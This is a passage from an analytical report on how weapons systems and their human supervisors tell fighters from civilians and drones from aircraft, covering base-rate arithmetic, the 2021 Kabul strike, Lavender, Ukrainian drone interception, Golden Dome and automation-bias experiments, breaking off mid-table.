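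In most rows, a drone's camera could record much the same scene for both acts. The acts differ in purpose, which an observer has to infer from the circumstances. The ICRC distinguishes this purpose from private motives. Civilians whom insurgents force to fight can lose their protection, while a driver who does not know that the car contains a bomb keeps it. The experts who advised the ICRC agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine motives in a split-second decision.

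A person whose continuing role in an armed group is to fight loses civilian status for as long as that role lasts. Recruiters, financiers and weapons smugglers remain civilians unless they also fight. Membership is seldom visible because armed groups keep few formal records, their members do not always wear uniforms, and a person may be tied to the group through clan or family.

Everyone else regains protection each time a hostile act ends, which lawyers call the revolving door. The ICRC defends it because past participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts this approach with the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which rejects the revolving door and weighs several factors instead of applying the ICRC's three fixed tests. Two allied armies could therefore give the same weapon different target classes.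 If there is doubt, the ICRC requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian.

A fighter without a uniform has no stable signature. A sensor can detect a man, a rifle or a hole beside a road, but none of these is enough to determine whether attacking him would be lawful, and the answer may change within the hour.

### The same detector in two settings

Suppose a detector catches 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The table applies these rates to a town with hidden fighters and to a rocket attack. The numbers are illustrative.

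| | Town in a counterinsurgency | Rocket attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 200 fighters | 20 rockets |
| Non-targets | 49,800 civilians | 2 civil aircraft |
| Real targets flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Non-targets flagged | 498 | 0.02 (expected) |
| Share of flags that are wrong | About 73% | About 0.1% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but most of its flags in the town are wrong because civilians outnumber fighters by 249 to 1. To cut the share of wrong flags to 10%, the designers would have to reduce the error rate from 1 civilian in 100 to about 1 in 2,500. The revolving door raises the share of wrong flags further. If all 200 fighters took part only occasionally, and 20 of them were doing so at a given moment, the detector would flag 18 lawful targets and about 500 protected people, so 97% of its flags would be wrong.

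Counting flags leaves out how many people each mistake kills. If each airliner carried 290 people, as Iran Air 655 did, and the defenders fired at everything the detector flagged and always hit, they would kill on average about 6 civilians in the rocket attack and 498 in the town. With 172 airliners in the sky instead of two, the rocket defence would also kill about 498 civilians on average, even though fewer than 9% of its flags would be wrong.

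In practice, a rocket detector should do much better than 1%, because airliners do not fly in unpowered arcs, while a detector that judged human conduct might well do worse.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If everyone flagged in the town passed through another detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes, only 162 fighters and 5 civilians would remain flagged. But a farmer who digs an irrigation ditch at night may look like a bomb-layer to both detectors and to the officer who reviews their results. Their agreement would then increase confidence in the identification without correcting it.

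### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the evacuation from Afghanistan, US forces watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence suggested that another attack was coming, involving a white Toyota Corolla. The people watching the drone video saw the driver stop at a place they already suspected and later load containers they took for explosives.

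The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The missile struck as he arrived home. It killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

The Pentagon first defended the strike, pointing to a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried a bomb. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its reconstruction of Ahmadi's day. Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication failures. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss. He recommended assigning someone on the strike team to challenge the others' view.

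The watchers interpreted each stop and each container in light of the original suspicion, so eight hours of observation did not provide the many independent checks it should have. An aid worker's ordinary errands came to look like preparations for an attack.

The number of lives at risk also favoured firing. By the threshold formula in the section on airliners, if a bombing would kill 180 people and a strike would kill ten bystanders, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the car holds a bomb exceeds about 5%. At that threshold, 19 strikes out of 20 would hit the wrong car. The law requires more certainty than this. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), an article by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, explains that the law forbids an attack if there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, though lesser doubt does not rule one out. The strike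 team apparently did not have that much doubt, although eight hours of video had not shown them what was in the containers.

### Signature strikes

For years, US drone operators in Pakistan also attacked people they could not name. Officials distinguished personality strikes, against known individuals, from signature strikes, against people whose behaviour matched a pattern they associated with militants. The pattern might be armed men travelling together or repeated visits to a suspect compound. Weapon designers use "signature" in much the same way, for a target's measurable features, but here those features are habits that many people in a region share.

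On 17 March 2011, a US strike killed about 40 people at a meeting in Datta Khel, in north-western Pakistan. According to *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, local elders had gathered to settle a dispute over a chromite mine and had told the nearby army post in advance. US officials maintained that the dead were militants. The accounts still conflict, though a few militants may have attended a mostly civilian meeting. From above, a large group of men, some of them armed, would look much the same whether they were militants or civilians.

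Long observation did not prevent a mistake in January 2015 either. A strike aimed at an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border, rather than at a named person, killed two hostages, the aid workers Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said that "hundreds of hours of surveillance" had led officials to believe no civilians were present. The captors had kept the hostages out of sight, so more hours of the same surveillance would probably not have revealed them.

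### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Israel's Lavender system replaced some of this watching with calculation, but sources disagree about what it did. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war described it to Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine. They said that Lavender rated Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. A manual check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

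The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, 10% of the 37,000. That would be under 0.2% of Gaza's population of more than two million, so Lavender could have had a far lower error rate than the detector in the table and still have misidentified thousands. The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they asked only whether a man had links to an armed group, they could have counted as correct some men whom the ICRC's guidance treats as civilians, such as financiers.

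Abraham's sources said that some errors came from phones that had changed hands. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) raises the same problem about targeting tools in general, noting that data from phone masts cannot locate a phone precisely or establish who is holding it. The report also criticises systems that learn the characteristics of known people and use them as proxies to find others. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch says it has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in war.

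The Iron Dome commander near Zikim had less than 20 seconds because a rocket imposes a deadline. Most of the men on such a list were not attacking anyone when they were reviewed, so reviewing them involved no comparable deadline. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while checking them for an hour each takes 37,000 hours, or roughly 18 years for one full-time analyst. If the officers' account is true, commanders chose the short decision window, since the military could have assigned more analysts or approved fewer targets.

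### People made these decisions

None of these cases involved an autonomous weapon. People approved the strikes in Kabul and Pakistan, and in both accounts of Lavender, people decided whom to bomb. The cases therefore provide no error rate for a machine that selects and attacks people by itself.

The Kabul case gives reason to doubt that a human supervisor could correct an autonomous drone's mistakes. Unlike most missile crews, the team in Kabul had hours to decide, but they lacked a fact that their sensors could not supply. An autonomous drone with the same video would have lacked it too, and a person asked to approve the shot would have seen the same pictures that had already misled a whole team.

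Lavender, as the officers described it, also raises a problem of volume. A program can propose targets much faster than people can investigate them, so a commander who wants to use all its proposals has to shorten the reviews. The work they described was close to the reflexive button-pressing that the United States told the UN involves little judgement.

These failures are also a reason not to treat human judgement as a reliable standard, and defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly ask whether a machine would have done worse.

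### Sentry guns: a person as target, in a closed zone

A gun that guards a closed border falls between missile defence and counterinsurgency. It targets people, but their location helps identify them as threats, since few people have an innocent reason to be there. In 2010 South Korea began testing one, Samsung's SGR-A1, in the Demilitarized Zone, the four-kilometre-wide strip between it and North Korea. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, makes the Super aEgis II, a turret that can detect a human figure in darkness at 2.2 km and warn the person through a loudspeaker. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator now had to enter a password to unlock the gun. Israeli soldiers in a control room fire machine guns mounted along the country's fence with Gaza.

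The supervisor of such a gun has plenty of time, since someone running at 3 metres a second would need 12 minutes to cover 2.2 km. An army gives up very little by requiring a person to approve each shot, unless it expects a mass assault or a break in the communications link. The need for speed that justifies Phalanx's automatic mode hardly applies here, which may be why customers wanted the lock.

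Schmitt and Thurnher provide the best legal argument for a sentry gun. They hold that an army can lawfully use a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers if the area has no civilians and the weapon can be confined to it. A fixed gun with a known range easily meets the geographical condition. They add that such weapons arguably need a time limit too, because few places stay free of civilians. A time limit is harder for a border gun to meet, because it may stand in the same place for years.

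Even the Korean border is not completely closed. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A gun set to fire at every intruder could have killed him. The same gun would endanger far more non-targets near Gaza, where people have farmed, collected scrap and protested close to the fence.

Crossing a fence is also only a proxy for hostile conduct. A refugee or smuggler who climbs it would not be taking a direct part in hostilities by the ICRC's tests. A warning and a chance to surrender reduce the risk, and machines can recognise raised hands, but a frightened person may run or freeze. Writing about policing, Human Rights Watch notes that people may not know how to behave when facing a machine, and that the machine might mistake their fear for a threat.

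### Could a machine tell fighters from civilians?

Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could ever interpret people's behaviour well enough, and wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons from targeting people. In its 2012 report, the group imagined a frightened mother running after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could recognise her fear and their game, while a machine might register only someone running towards it and two armed individuals. In its 2025 report, the group argues that machines lack the emotions and cultural knowledge needed to interpret such clues.

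Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that this overstates how much a soldier needs to understand. In Heller's view, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is mostly object recognition. Soldiers wear uniforms, people who surrender make recognised gestures, and many forms of direct participation, such as firing at troops or delivering ammunition to the front, are visible acts. In the toy gun example, a machine first has to establish whether the guns are real, and one commercial system already recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. If the mother shouts that they are toys, a machine could translate her words faster than most soldiers.

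Heller concedes that if the guns look real and the mother says nothing clear, a person would understand the scene better than a machine would. But he asks readers to picture a realistic soldier, such as a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified, and has recently seen a friend die. That soldier might well shoot the children. Heller's standard is whether machines can follow the law at least as well as people do in such conditions, and he expects they eventually will.

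The Kabul case supports his view of people, though the watchers there were at screens rather than in a firefight. His confidence in object recognition is less convincing for counterinsurgency. Suppose that all 200 fighters in the illustrative town are armed and that one civilian in ten carries a gun for protection. A perfect gun detector would flag the 200 fighters and 4,980 civilians, so 96% of the people it flagged would be civilians. Better cameras would not change that figure, because the detector would already be identifying every gun correctly.

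Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that fighters and civilians may look alike and carry the same weapons, and that telling them apart when nobody is fighting will probably be practically impossible for soldiers as well as machines. He argues that both should hold fire until someone commits a hostile act. This would narrow the targets from everyone who might be a fighter to people who are, for example, aiming weapons at friendly troops.

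Defining targets by what people do is the most promising proposal, and a machine can follow such a rule more easily than a frightened soldier can, because the machine has no life of its own to protect. But Wood admits that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay roadside bombs are hard to detect, and a cautious program would let most of them go. When the machine is escorting a patrol, this puts the soldiers at greater risk. The program would still make some errors, since a shopkeeper who shoots at looting soldiers is firing a weapon but, under the ICRC's guidance, is not taking part in the hostilities.

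Schmitt and Thurnher would let designers quantify doubt about whether a person is a lawful target. A sensor reading that suggests a child would lower the estimated likelihood, a weapon would raise it, and the machine would hold fire whenever the doubt exceeded a preset level. Commanders could allow more doubt in a battle than in a quiet district. They acknowledge that writing such software would be very hard.

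That likelihood depends on the share of the population that is fighting as well as on sensor readings. A flag that is right 27% of the time in the illustrative town would be right 99% of the time if half the town were fighters. Someone has to supply the machine with that share, and in an insurgency it is often the figure an army knows least about.

Wood also challenges the idea that a weapon which predictably mistakes civilians for soldiers must be unlawful. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone that recognises uniforms would kill the soldiers, but also three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that an attacker using either weapon would be directing it at a military objective, and that the law would require choosing the drone because it kills fewer civilians.

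Wood is right that a ban on the drone would cost lives in that building. But people had identified the headquarters before the drone arrived. On a village street there may be no such objective, and then the attack rests entirely on how the machine classifies a person. Wood's broader position allows for this, since he judges each deployment separately and accepts that some would be unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher are stricter about design, and say that an anti-personnel weapon intended for cities, where fighters and civilians mix, is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell them apart.

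How well machines or soldiers would have to perform is therefore partly a factual question, but counterinsurgency produces poor data for answering it. When a battery shoots down the wrong aircraft, its own side usually finds out within hours. After a strike on a remote village, the attacker may have little evidence beyond the video that prompted it. The truth about Kabul came out because reporters could reach the house and speak to the family. The New York Times reported in 2012 that US officials counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them. Engineers who tested a machine against such records would score many of its mistakes as successes.

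## Drone interception: many cheap targets and few supervisors

The team in Kabul had eight hours to judge one car, while a crew defending a city against drones has minutes to judge dozens of targets. Russia's main attack drone, the Iranian-designed Shahed, is a small unmanned propeller aircraft that flies to a set point and explodes. Russia launched about 2,800 Shaheds at Ukraine in 2023 and more than 41,500, or nearly 200 a day, in the first seven months of 2026, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026).

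### Thirty seconds for each drone

A single Shahed is slow enough to give defenders plenty of time. If it flies at 50 m/s and the interceptor at 80 m/s, with the same radar range (25 km), kill range (5 km) and reaction time (10 seconds) as the example in the first section, the decision window is about five and a half minutes, compared with 7 seconds for the 900 m/s missile.

Now suppose 60 drones arrive over 10 minutes and three operators share them. The time for each decision is

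T × m / n

where T is the length of the attack, m the number of operators and n the number of decisions. Here it is 600 × 3 / 60 = 30 seconds, less than a tenth of the window for one drone. In that time an operator has to notice the track, look at it, decide, and move on to the next.

The number of launch decisions can also exceed the number of incoming drones. In February 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). President Zelensky has put their average success rate at over 60%. The two figures probably count different things, since some interceptors never find a target. Either rate means more than one launch per drone destroyed, which leaves less time for each approval if a person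 has to approve every launch.

| Change to the example | Time for each decision |
|---|---|
| None: 60 drones, 10 minutes, three operators | 30 s |
| Half of the drones arrive in the first two minutes | 12 s during those minutes |
| Every launch needs approval and 60% of interceptors succeed | 18 s |
| Every launch needs approval and about one in four succeeds | 7 s |
| Twelve operators instead of three | 120 s |

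Foam and plywood decoys now make up about a third of the drones in mass attacks. Russia sends them to use up interceptors and overload the people and radars that look for targets. If 20 of the 60 drones were decoys and an operator could dismiss each decoy in 10 seconds, the operator would have 40 seconds for each of the other 40 drones. But an operator who is unsure whether a drone is a decoy has little reason to hold fire, because an interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000 and a Shahed about $35,000.

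Pilots in Kyiv, Lviv or even abroad can now fly interceptors near the front, according to Pakhnyuk (2026) in *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*. This gives Ukraine more operators to draw on, and people in a quiet region could help one under attack. But manpower shortages create pressure for each operator to control more drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a unit that has one operator run a raid by five bomber drones.

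Faster drones leave less time to intercept them. Against a jet-powered drone flying at 140 m/s, the same illustrative defence would have about 70 seconds instead of five and a half minutes, and an interceptor slower than its target can make only one attempt, head-on. According to Defence24's figures, about half of the 5,800 attack drones that Russia builds each month are jet-powered.

### Approving the strike after the launch

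Interfax-Ukraine's *F-drones showed the operation of the world's first 100% autonomous copter drone-interceptor* reports the maker's description of how its LITAVR interceptor works. A radar supplies the target's coordinates and the operator presses Start. The drone takes off, works out its own path, catches up with the target and locks on to it. A few hundred metres from the target, it slows down and follows it until the operator presses Intercept, then finishes the attack by itself.

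Going by this company's account of a field test, LITAVR's operator can launch on weak evidence and decide whether to engage later, on better evidence. A Patriot crew commits itself when it launches, although it can still abort. If the target still has 10 km to fly at 50 m/s, LITAVR's operator has 200 seconds to call somebody and ask about it. The operator can also use the interceptor to look at the target up close, as a fighter pilot can. The crews who shot down the Tornado and the airliners could not do this.

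The arrangement needs an interceptor that is clearly faster than its target and a radio link that survives jamming. According to The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*, most of Ukraine's interceptors are too slow for jet drones. They could not follow one while a person decided whether to engage.

Other designs put the human step earlier or leave it out. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has described a system tested in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator picks an enemy drone on a screen and orders the attack, and the interceptor does the rest (Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești* (2026)). According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, another interceptor, Octopus, is designed to find and destroy drones without a person approving each interception.

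Ukraine is buying 8,000 Octopus interceptor drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Kyiv to buy 8,000 Octopus interceptor drones for Ukrainian military*). The defence ministry calls Octopus self-guided and says it works under electronic jamming. A self-guided drone may still need approval to attack, so the claim that Octopus attacks without approval rests mainly on The Cipher Brief. The claim is plausible, though, because jamming could cut off an interceptor that had to wait for a final command.

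### Gun turrets that aim themselves

On 5 October 2026 the Ukrainian Air Force announced that robotic turrets had shot down jet drones for the first time. Zelensky had said a day earlier that twelve turrets were in the areas where these drones were most active, including around Kyiv.

The Sky Sentinel turret carries an ordinary Browning heavy machine gun. Its computer follows the target by camera and calculates when and where to fire, allowing for the drone's speed and the wind, according to austereaero's *Ukraine Is Using AI-Controlled Machine Guns to Shoot Down Jet-Powered Drones*. A bullet that averages 700 m/s takes 1.4 seconds to travel a kilometre, during which a jet drone crossing at 140 m/s moves about 200 metres. The gun has to aim that far ahead of the drone, which people do badly at such speeds.

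Fedorov has described a turret of this kind from Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. It detects and tracks the drone and computes its path, and the operator confirms with one press of a button, according to Censor.NET's *AI turret for intercepting enemy drones has seen combat use*. If the gun can hit at 1.5 km, a jet drone flying straight at it is in range for 11 seconds. In that time the operator has to decide whether to shoot, which is the only decision the computer does not make.

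The Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that artificial intelligence had "eliminated human error". That is a fair description of the aiming but not of the choice of target, where a computer can make its own mistakes. Ihnat gave short range as the turrets' main limitation, but it also helps contain those mistakes, since a machine gun cannot reach an airliner at cruising height.

### Intelic's test in the Netherlands

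Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes an interception that the Dutch software company Intelic staged in late September 2026 at a disused airbase by the North Sea. Intelic's program, Nexus, combined data from other companies' radars, sensors and cameras and identified a mock attacker. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to confirm that it was an enemy drone. A person made the final decision to launch an AI-guided interceptor, which hit the target.

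Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous. He also said commanders facing a jet-propelled drone sometimes have only a few seconds to decide whether to fire. The test involved one target and people who expected it, so it is not evidence of how well human approval would work against 60 drones.

Anika Kempter, an engineer at Intelic, said that automation takes minutes off the time between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down, because Ukrainian forces sometimes still pass on decisions by phone or chat app. An ordinary Shahed flies 9 km in three minutes. Nearly all of the time saved comes from connecting the equipment, and removing the person who approves the launch would save a few more seconds. Intelic, which has a €30 million contract with the Dutch defence ministry, has an interest in advertising both, but a buyer can connect the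 equipment and keep the person who approves the launch.

### Lasers

A laser beam reaches its target at once, so no decision time is lost to an interceptor's flight, but the beam still has to stay on one spot for several seconds. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, point out that a laser can engage only one target at a time, so a person or a machine has to choose the order.

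Suppose a laser reaches 5 km, needs 5 seconds to destroy a drone and takes 2 seconds to swing to the next. Twenty drones arriving together at 50 m/s are in range for 100 seconds, long enough for the laser to destroy 14. If an operator spends 5 seconds approving each target before the beam moves, the total falls to 8. If the operator approves the next target while the beam is still burning the current one, the total returns to 14. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that how much approval reduces the number of drones destroyed depends heavily on whether the weapon has to wait for it.

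Israel's version is Iron Beam. According to Egozi's *AI-Driven Iron Beam Laser Air Defense Delivered to IDF*, its software analyzes a threat's path, speed, height and type and chooses between the laser and an interceptor missile. A person has to approve Iron Dome's missile launches, but it is unclear whether each laser shot needs the same approval.

Iron Beam has done less than its publicity suggested. Smaller or earlier versions shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in autumn 2024, and the military received the first full system in December 2025. According to the Greek news site Newsbomb, the military then made only limited use of Iron Beam in the war with Iran, and the air force said it needed 14 batteries to make a real difference. *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reported in August that the system was still not operational. By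 November, sources were telling The Jerusalem Post to expect a bigger role by the end of the year.

A Western observer quoted in *Lasers against Hezbollah* (Lappin, 2026) considered detection harder than interception. Detecting a drone 10 km farther out would also give supervisors another 200 seconds.

### What else is in the sky

In early 2026, the US military had a laser on the Mexican border for use against drug cartels' drones. On 25 February its crew shot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. In a joint statement, quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*, the agencies called the aircraft "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, far from populated areas and airliners.

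Customs and Border Protection had not told the Pentagon that it would be flying there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. The same laser system had recently targeted a party balloon that its users mistook for a cartel drone.

Neither mistake came from a mass attack. The crew lacked a flight schedule, which a phone call could have supplied. The Patriot crews of 2003 had similarly lacked a good picture of the airspace. Three Democrats in Congress blamed poor training and coordination (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich (2026), in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*). Two weeks earlier, a dispute over using a laser near El Paso had led the aviation regulator to close the city's airspace, and effectively its airport, for about eight hours.

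Military officials said in September that the laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks, while the number probing the border fell by 75% (CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026)).

Holding fire can be a worse mistake than firing wrongly. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

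Small drones are therefore a broad target class in one sense, because friendly drones, large birds and balloons can match their size and speed, and the skies over Ukraine are full of Ukraine's own drones. This hardly matters under the threshold formula in the section on airliners. No one is aboard a balloon or a friendly drone, so C is zero, and firing saves lives on average even if the chance of a real attack is tiny. The dangerous mistake is to fire on an aircraft with people aboard, such as a light aircraft, which can cruise at about the same speed as a Shahed.

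That suggests a better use of the operators' time. If the software marked three of the 60 tracks as large enough to have a pilot, each operator could study one of them for several minutes and leave the rest to automatic mode. The plan would fail if the software misclassified a light aircraft as a drone, as Patriot's software misclassified jets as missiles, so requiring a camera image before any strike would be sensible. LITAVR's pause behind its target would leave time to take one.

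A drone destroyed over a city can fall on the city with its warhead, so defenders want to hit it before it gets there, which requires a longer kill range and an earlier decision. The amount of civil air traffic also matters. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in 2022, so its crews have had far fewer airliners to worry about than a laser crew near El Paso.

### Approval in name only

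The Cipher Brief argues that armies can formally keep a person in the loop after the conditions that made human approval meaningful have gone. Its main example is an offensive system, Ukraine's Avengers, which can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to check. That averages one every 50 seconds, day and night, but ten analysts working at once would have more than eight minutes for each. As with Lavender, the time available for each check depends as much on the number of reviewers as on the volume.

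The piece also makes the opposing case that, in a mass drone attack, requiring approval for every interception can kill more people than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules.

A rough calculation supports this for Ukraine. Suppose each of the three operators needs 45 seconds to judge a drone properly, so they can judge 40 of the 60 and the other 20 fly on. If an automatic system would have stopped 60% of those 20, requiring approval lets 12 more drones through. If one in fifty of these kills somebody, that means an average of 0.24 more deaths per attack. The one-in-fifty rate is probably too low, since Ukraine's prime minister counted 288 people killed in the first three weeks of September, when Russia launched 2,100 jet drones and 136 missiles.

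But automatic mode also puts aircraft at risk. An airliner with 150 people aboard and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken for a drone adds 0.15 expected deaths. With two such airliners in the area during an attack, the added risk would outweigh everything automation saved. The case for automatic mode is therefore strong when civil airspace is closed, but very weak on the Texas border, where airliners pass every day and the drones that reach the ground seldom kill anyone.

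Real operators short of time would probably approve each interception in a few seconds rather than let 20 drones through, and the city would be about as safe as under automatic mode. This situation deserves the label "in name only", because the approvals would catch almost no errors while the operators remained responsible for those errors. A commander in that position does better to admit that the crew is on the loop, give it the power to stop all firing at once, and save case-by-case approval for tracks that might have people aboard.

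The Cipher Brief similarly recommends that armed forces state the human's role in each type of mission and the trade-offs of that role, and that they keep human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions. Bode and Watts's worry about habit also applies here, because soldiers who learn from intercepting Shaheds that the machine is nearly always right may trust a system like Avengers just as much, even though its targets can be people.

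### Golden Dome and the automation dial

The planners of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned shield over the United States, make the same argument about the number of targets, though the shield would face missiles rather than swarms of cheap drones. An attendee at an industry briefing in August 2025 contrasted the dozen or so missiles that North Korea or Iran might fire with "dozens and dozens or hundreds from Russia or China" (Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025)).

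Officials and contractors have not described one agreed role for people:

- Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, said the system must make decisions without human input (Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).
- Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that "full auto mode" may sometimes be necessary, after proper testing (SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025)).
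- Dan Wald, also of Booz Allen, proposed moving people from in the loop to on the loop, and cutting the number needed from a dozen to two.
- Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, also wanted fewer soldiers, but with points at which the software must hand a decision back to a person (Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025)).

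Booz Allen is one of 12 companies with contracts to develop prototypes for the shield's space-based interceptors, so its staff are not neutral about how much automation the shield needs.

Gen. Michael Guetlein, who heads the Golden Dome programme, wants operators to choose the level of automation, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test* (2026)). In September 2026 he said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift towards automation as a threat accelerates.

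Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme but object that this describes an adjustable level of autonomy without saying who adjusts it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system must refuse, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. Phalanx crews face a similar question on a smaller scale when they decide whether to change the weapon's mode, and on Stark nobody changed it.

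One proposed remedy is to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel does with its rocket warnings, which go out automatically within seconds of a radar detection. But a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false launch by Golden Dome could destroy an aircraft or alarm a nuclear power. Rules that are good enough for sirens would therefore need far more testing before they controlled interceptors.

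The first stage of Golden Dome may not need the most automatic setting. Guetlein has said that by 2028 this stage should protect against a limited strike on the country's leadership or an attack by a "rogue nation", with the full version following by 2035 (Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*). If a crew had 10 minutes to decide on a dozen missiles, Wald's two people could split them and spend 100 seconds on each. With 300 missiles, they would have 4 seconds for each, and a dozen people would have 24.

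## Experiments on people who check a machine's identification under time pressure

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often supervisors catch a machine's mistakes, because a mistake that a supervisor stops rarely leads to an inquiry. Experiments can count both the mistakes people catch and the ones they miss. In the experiments closest to the supervisor's task, people look at an aircraft and decide whether to accept a computer's identification of it.

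### Nine thousand volunteers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, the researchers covered parts of the aircraft and gave them 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

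In most rounds, the participant then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random, so advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

People changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer about half the time, so people changed their answer in at most 46% of the cases where the advice contradicted it. Those with the least background in AI switched to the algorithm's answer 20% of the time, those with a middling background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they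 know. People who had failed every practice picture switched more than 25% of the time after the algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Describing the algorithm as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it counts both people who accept a good correction and people misled by bad advice. Practice scores averaged 53%, when guessing would give 50%, which suggests that many participants could hardly do the task. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to follow an adviser who supposedly can.

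### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had been to university. This time they separated correct advice from incorrect advice, using the five easier rounds, in which participants could still identify the aircraft from what was visible.

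When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in about 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the matched public in about 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' odds of following the wrong advice were about 60% lower. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, though they say they cannot prove it. Their finding that background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice counts against the AI part of that explanation. The cadets also differed from the public in that they took the test three years later, all attended one American academy, and earned a little course credit.

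The paper's figures for rejecting correct advice, which it calls algorithm aversion, are 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. It concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The figures do not support that conclusion, because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was wrong. The paper's total for cadets is 516 trials, about the number expected if every such trial is counted (236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 44% of rounds with AI advice ≈ 520). The percentages also appear to include people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it.

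Apart from the practice scores, the figures below are rough corrected estimates that assume participants' first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as their answers during practice.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
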